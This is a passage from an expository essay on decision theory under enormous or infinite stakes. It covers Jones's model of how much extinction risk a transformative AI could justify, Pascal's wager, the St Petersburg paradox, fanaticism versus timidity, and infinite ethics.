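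Jones then imagines a single decision about whether to use a powerful AI system. Either it kills everyone at once or it immediately makes everyone's consumption infinite. People should use it if the probability of extinction is below

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*v*) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*g*/*r*)

In this formula, *v* is the value of a year of life, which is 6 years of consumption, and *g* is economic growth without AI, which is 2% a year. The discount rate *r* is also 2% a year, and half of it reflects each person's chance of dying. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. The 1/7 is the share of the maximum utility that people lack today. Ordinary growth would eventually close much of that gap anyway, which halves the benefit of closing it now and gives the factor of 1/2. With γ = 3, the result is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%.

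The table shows the highest acceptable risk for three kinds of AI. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than very fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because wealth doesn't reduce the value of an extra year of life. Even if people already had all the consumption they could benefit from, halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk.

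If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1, which put a ceiling on utility. But economists estimate γ from choices about ordinary amounts of money. Nobody has observed how much people would value a trillion times today's consumption, so the ceiling comes from extending a formula far beyond the evidence for it.

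The ceiling also applies only to each year's utility, so the total over time can still be infinite. Jones tries a much lower discount rate, which falls to 0.05% a year if AI halves the death rate. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk then rises to 91%. As the discount rate approaches zero, the total utility of the future with AI grows without limit, while the total without AI stays finite. If AI does not lengthen lives, lower discounting instead cuts the acceptable risk to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more.

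Jones does not present these percentages as advice. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction would be much worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Pascal's wager

Accepting any risk for an infinite prize is an old idea. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence. Belief costs a finite amount and might bring infinite happiness. If *p* is the probability that it does, the expected utility of believing is

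*p* × ∞ − a finite cost = ∞

The expected utility is infinite for every *p* above zero, so a 1% chance of the infinite prize has the same expected utility as a 99% chance, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer the better odds. The philosopher Antony Duff pointed out in 1986 that someone who ignores the wager might still come to believe in God by accident. Ignoring it then has infinite expected utility too, so Pascal's calculation doesn't favor believing.

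If there is also some chance of infinite misery, the calculation includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The singularity raises this problem because a technology that could create endless happiness could presumably also create endless suffering.

One can repair part of the calculation by adding a rule that a higher chance of the same infinite prize is always better. This rule correctly ranks a 99% chance above a 1% chance. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it fits naturally with what they call infinity obsession, a willingness to give up any finite good, however large, to raise the chance of an infinite one by any amount, however small.

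In their example from the far future, our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. They can spend their resources on an extremely good but finite utopia, or on research into ways of achieving infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure will make them more certain that the research is hopeless, but they will continue unless they become completely certain, which may never happen.

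The same rule can also favour caution. Suppose a society could use a dangerous AI system now, with a 99.99% risk of extinction, or first reduce the risk to 50%. If the infinite prize would be just as good later, the society should wait, because waiting gives it a much better chance of the prize. Jones's result for γ of 1 or less holds only when the society cannot wait.

### The St Petersburg game

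Unbounded utility causes trouble even if every prize is finite. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Half of all games yield only 2 units, and about one in 500 yields more than a thousand. Yet anyone who maximises expected utility should give up any finite amount to play.

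In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli discussed a version with money in an article for the St Petersburg academy of sciences. He suggested that each extra coin is worth less to a richer person, and that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. This solves the original puzzle, but the economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back. If utility is the number of times one must double a dollar to reach the prize, then prizes of $4, $16, $256 and $65,536 are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Continuing the series makes the expected utility infinite again, and only a ceiling on utility rules out every such game.

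The infinite result also conflicts with simple principles of choice. Suppose you and a friend each hold a ticket for a separate game. Whatever finite amount your ticket pays, you would rather have your friend's unplayed ticket. It seems to follow that you should prefer your friend's ticket even before you play yours, but the two are equally good. Adding one unit to every prize also improves the game, yet its expected utility is still infinite.

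A limit on prizes removes the problem. If the largest prize were 8.3 × 10¹²¹ units, one for each bit that the reachable universe could store, the game would be worth only about 406 units. The paradox therefore depends on prizes that grow without limit, beyond what physics seems to allow.

### The devil's tickets

A ceiling on utility causes its own problems, as Beckstead and Thomas explain with a story. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ten-year ticket that has a 99.9% chance of working, and you accept. He then offers a hundred years, with 99.9% of the previous probability, and you accept again. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and hardly changes the risk. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so you almost certainly die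 that night.

Every exchange seemed like an improvement, yet the final ticket seems much worse than the first. There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness** means accepting that the final ticket really is better. A reckless person would exchange any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- **Timidity** means refusing one of the exchanges. At some point, a timid person would turn down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk.
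- **Non-transitivity** means that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

People who maximise expected value are reckless if value has no ceiling, because there is always a prize good enough to make up for a small probability. They are timid if value has a ceiling, because someone already close to it has almost nothing left to gain.

Suppose the utility of *y* happy years is *y*/(*y* + 100). You would accept five exchanges and then stop, with a 99.5% chance of living 100,000 years. You would refuse the sixth exchange even if the devil offered an unlimited number of years, because 100,000 years already provide more than 99.9% of the maximum utility.

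Stopping there looks sensible. But in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can avoid choosing a general theory. They managed without formal decision theory for most of history, he says, and can put it aside when enormous values lead to paradoxes. This may be good advice for someone talking to the devil. It also undermines arguments for taking great risks in pursuit of infinite value, since those arguments rely on the same formal methods. However, putting the theory aside does not tell people how much a small chance of a vast future is worth, which they still have to decide.

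### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept recklessness, or something very close to it, which they call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates it with a choice between two charities. One would spend $2,000 on bed nets and certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The other would research computers made of positronium, a combination of electrons and their antiparticles that may be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers could run infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager, after Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea.

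Suppose the donation has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed. If value has no ceiling, the research has the higher expected value, and it would still be the better choice if the bed nets saved a billion lives. Most people would find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that human intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable:

- In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.
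- Many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.
- In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

These mistakes are a good reason not to reject fanaticism on intuition alone, but they are not evidence for it. Someone who wrongly ignores a 1% risk may still be right to ignore a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

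Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that rejecting it is worse. One of his arguments uses a series of small exchanges like the devil's. Another, which he calls the Egyptology Objection, concerns events that nobody can now affect. Suppose the value of the world is *T*/(*T* + 100), where *T* is the number of happy lives that ever exist. You can either create ten happy lives for certain or take a 5% chance of creating 1,000.

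| Happy lives that already exist or have existed | Value added by ten lives for certain | Expected value added by the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 | 0.045 | Ten lives |
| A million | About 1 in a billion | About 5 in a billion | The gamble |

The choice therefore depends on how many people were happy in the past. To decide which charity to support, you might first have to study life in ancient Egypt, even though your donation cannot change it. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) defends this argument against objections by the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

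Wilkinson's related Indology Objection is to views on which people know they would prefer one option whatever they learned about such remote events, but do not prefer it until they learn more. Some alternatives to expected utility have this problem, but expected utility with a ceiling does not, because an option that is better in every possible case is also better on average.

One could avoid the Egyptology Objection by applying the ceiling only to the difference one's own actions make. The ten lives would then be better whatever happened in Egypt. But this would lead to other strange results, as MacAskill and Moorhouse found when they compared ceilings on the whole universe with ceilings on humanity's effects.

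### What else a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas add cases that do not rely on ancient history. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the maximum value, and that someone will toss a fair coin for your future:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ happy years | One hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | One hour and one second of misery |

Option B offers 10⁷⁰ times as many happy years in return for one extra second of misery. But if the extra years add less value than the second takes away, option A is the better choice. The odds are even, so people's difficulty in thinking about tiny probabilities can't explain this strange result.

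A second case concerns a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and will save 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer offers an upgrade that would raise this to 10,000 lives, except in the 1% of cases where a fault would reduce it to 999. A further upgrade would save 100,000 lives, or 998 with the fault. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, but saves nobody if it is faulty. If value has a low enough upper limit, the original machine is better than this one. At least one upgrade must then have been a mistake, although each saves ten times as many lives in 99% of cases and only one fewer in the rest.

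Even if total value has a ceiling, it can still be better to bet on an unlikely event. Imagine a utopia whose historians believe that life has always been wonderful. If they are right, total value is already close to its maximum, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. But they cannot rule out that earlier generations suffered terribly and later ones falsified the records. If that happened, total value is far below the ceiling, and helping even a few people would add much more. An action that helps a few people only if the records were falsified could therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if they were not.

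Some of these problems depend on where the ceiling is. If it is far above anything people could achieve, value rises almost in proportion to the number of happy lives in every realistic choice, and the machine's first few upgrades are all worth having. The strange results return only at much larger numbers. But a high ceiling rules out infinite value without removing most of what people dislike about fanaticism, because a tiny chance of an enormous good can still outweigh a smaller, certain one. If the best possible future is 10³⁰ times as good as saving one life, a one in 10²⁰ chance of achieving it is worth as much as saving ten billion lives.

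### If physics is wrong

Sandberg and Manheim's argument that value must be finite would remove these problems only if we were certain of it, because good decisions depend on everything that might be true. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure that physics rules out infinite value. If utility has no ceiling, the remaining one-in-a-million chance has infinite expected utility, and the finite possibilities no longer affect the result. One in a million may be too low, because physicists do not know whether dark energy will always drive galaxies out of reach.

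Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this objection, but they give two reasons to doubt that new physics would allow infinities. New theories usually build on old ones, as Einstein's theory explained gravity without abolishing it. New theories have also tended to impose stricter limits, as relativity did by ruling out speeds that Newton's laws allowed. These reasons suggest that the chance is small, but if utility is unbounded, a small chance is enough for the objection to stand.

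Sandberg and Manheim therefore fall back on their claim that some probabilities are too small to use in decisions. In their example, Robert can choose either $1 for certain or a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Even if he won, it would be hard to convince him, because his bank statement might be wrong and his friends and the newspapers might be mistaken or lying. They suppose that all this evidence together might favour his having won by 10⁵⁰ to 1, which is far too little to overcome the initial odds. They consider it absurd for Robert to choose an outcome that he could never believe had happened.

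The example proves less than it seems to. Suppose someone thoroughly shuffles two packs of cards and lays each out in a row. The chance of getting that exact arrangement was about one in 10¹³⁵, far lower than Robert's chance of winning, yet anyone who looks at the cards can be confident of what they are. Fraud and delusion are much more likely explanations of Robert's evidence than a win. The cards have no comparable rival explanation, because a mistake in reading them could have produced any of a vast number of other arrangements.

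It is also unclear why people must be able to confirm an outcome for it to matter. Someone who leaves money to a medical charity in their will may never learn whether it saved anyone, but that does not make the donation pointless.

Even if one accepts the principle, it doesn't answer the objection about physics. Sandberg and Manheim set the minimum probability by the greatest possible strength of evidence, which they generously take to be the number of quantum states of the visible universe. That number has about 4 × 10¹²² digits. A one-in-a-million chance that physics is wrong is far above this minimum, so their rule doesn't exclude it, and multiplying that chance by an infinite value still gives infinity.

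A higher minimum probability, such as one in a billion, would exclude more possibilities, but people could then ignore almost any outcome by dividing it into versions specific enough to fall below the minimum. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better rule that ignores only the very best and very worst results of a gamble, except to break ties. But if the minimum were one in a billion, a chance slightly above that of creating one happy life could count as better than a chance slightly below it of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives. The rule also wouldn't exclude an infinite prize whose probability was slightly above the minimum.

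Sandberg and Manheim's more promising reply is that maximising expected value makes most sense for bets that people can repeat. A person might reasonably prefer a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200. If the same offer will come many times, the gamble becomes more attractive because wins and losses average out. Whether physics allows infinite value is a single question with one answer, so nothing averages out. This supports caution about one enormous gamble. But anyone cautious enough to refuse any prize, however large, when the odds are long enough is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and has to accept at least some of the drawbacks of timidity.

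### Uncertainty about utility itself

Doubts about ethics can have the same effect as doubts about physics. Suppose you are 99% sure that Jones's γ is 2 and think there is a 1% chance that it is 1. If you average the two theories by their probabilities, an immediate singularity with infinite consumption is worth

0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞

You would then accept almost any risk of extinction, even though you are nearly certain that infinite consumption would make life only slightly better. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result. If you treat uncertainty about value like uncertainty about facts, and give any weight at all to a reckless theory, your preferences must be reckless too.

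This is more plausibly a reason not to average moral theories in this way than a reason to be reckless. A person could instead follow the theory they think is most likely to be right. Sandberg and Manheim mention another method, in which the theories bargain like parties in a parliament, with influence in proportion to their probability. A party with 1% of the seats can win some concessions but can't decide every vote, however strongly its members feel.

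### If the universe already contains infinite value

An infinite universe creates a different problem, even if people can produce only finite amounts of happiness. Many cosmologists think that space may be infinite, with infinitely many planets and happy beings. Bostrom explained in a 2011 paper on infinite ethics that if the total value of the universe is already infinite, neither saving a life nor killing someone changes it, because adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite. If the universe also contains infinitely much suffering, its total value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. A person who judges actions by the total value of the universe would have no reason to do anything.

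Sandberg and Manheim reply that only the difference an action makes is relevant to a decision, and that this difference is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, set out a precise rule of this kind, which nearly every proposal in the field implies. To compare two worlds, one subtracts each person's wellbeing in one world from the same person's wellbeing in the other, and then adds up the differences:

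| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Each of infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both worlds have an infinite total, but the differences add up to 1, so World 1 is better. The rule gives an answer only if the differences add up to the same sum in any order.

A similar rule covers risky choices. Suppose one option gives Ann 2 units of wellbeing for certain and Ben a 50% chance of 2. The other gives Ann and Cara each a 50% chance of 2. Everyone else has a 50% chance of 1 unit either way. The first option is better, because the expected wellbeing of Ann, Ben and Cara adds up to 3 instead of 2. One can ignore everyone else even if the choice changes which of them are lucky, as long as it does not change each person's chances.

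This is useful because small actions may have endless unpredictable effects. A change in gravity today could in principle alter which conscious brains form by random motion after the last stars have died. But nobody can predict how, so each possible brain's chance of forming is the same whatever one does, and these chances cancel out when actions are compared.

### Helping everyone and treating everyone alike

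The repair requires giving up a natural idea of impartiality. Imagine infinitely many people whose levels of wellbeing are

…, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, …

with exactly one person at each level and no end to the list in either direction. Now double everyone's wellbeing. The person at ¼ moves to ½, the person at ½ moves to 1, and so on. Everyone is better off, so the world seems better. But there is still exactly one person at each level. If it doesn't matter who has which level, the new world is exactly as good as the old one.

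In a finite population, improving everyone's life always changes the list of welfare levels. In an infinite population it may not, so people have to choose between two principles that both seem obvious: that a world is better if everyone in it is better off, and that it makes no difference who has which life. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule keeps the first principle. It keeps the second when only finitely many people exchange places, as when Ann and Ben swap lives, but not for all infinite rearrangements.

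Helping people can also conflict with improving each moment, as the philosopher James Cain showed in 1995. Suppose infinitely many immortals begin in misery, and one of them moves into permanent bliss each day. In a second world, they all begin in bliss, and one moves into permanent misery each day. Each person is better off in the first world, where a finite period of misery is followed by endless bliss. But on any given day, the first world has infinitely many miserable people and only finitely many blissful ones, while the second has the reverse. The first world is therefore better if people are what matter, but the second is better if we add up value day by day.

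Mathematicians have proved that no ranking of infinite worlds that anyone could write down explicitly can meet three conditions at once: compare every pair of worlds, count a world as better when everyone in it is better off, and ignore swaps among finitely many people. A usable theory that keeps the last two conditions must therefore leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

### When an action could have infinite effects

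Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule works best when an action predictably affects only finitely many people, which would not be true of a singularity that led to infinite computing or the creation of new universes. The rule still gives clear answers in some infinite cases. It counts raising the chance of an infinite population of happy people from 50% to 51% as an improvement, and it ranks a 99% chance above a 1% chance, which Pascal's calculation could not do. But it counts each such improvement as infinitely large, so under the rule any finite sacrifice would be worth making to raise the chance by even a trillionth of a percentage point.

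Suppose our descendants might create a universe with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, and a decision today would make this more likely. Total welfare grows without limit if we count two happy people for every miserable one, but falls without limit if we count two miserable people for every happy one. Both methods eventually include everyone, so adding up welfare gives no clear answer about whether the new universe would be good or bad.

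The difficulty remains even if only one person in a million is miserable. There are still infinitely many miserable people, and one can choose an order in which they outnumber the happy ones at every stage. Counting outwards from a point in space would give the answer most people would expect, because happy people would soon greatly outnumber miserable ones, but it makes the value of a world depend on where its inhabitants live. If the same people moved so that the miserable ones were closer together and the happy ones farther apart, a universe that had counted as infinitely good could count as infinitely bad, although nobody's life had become worse.
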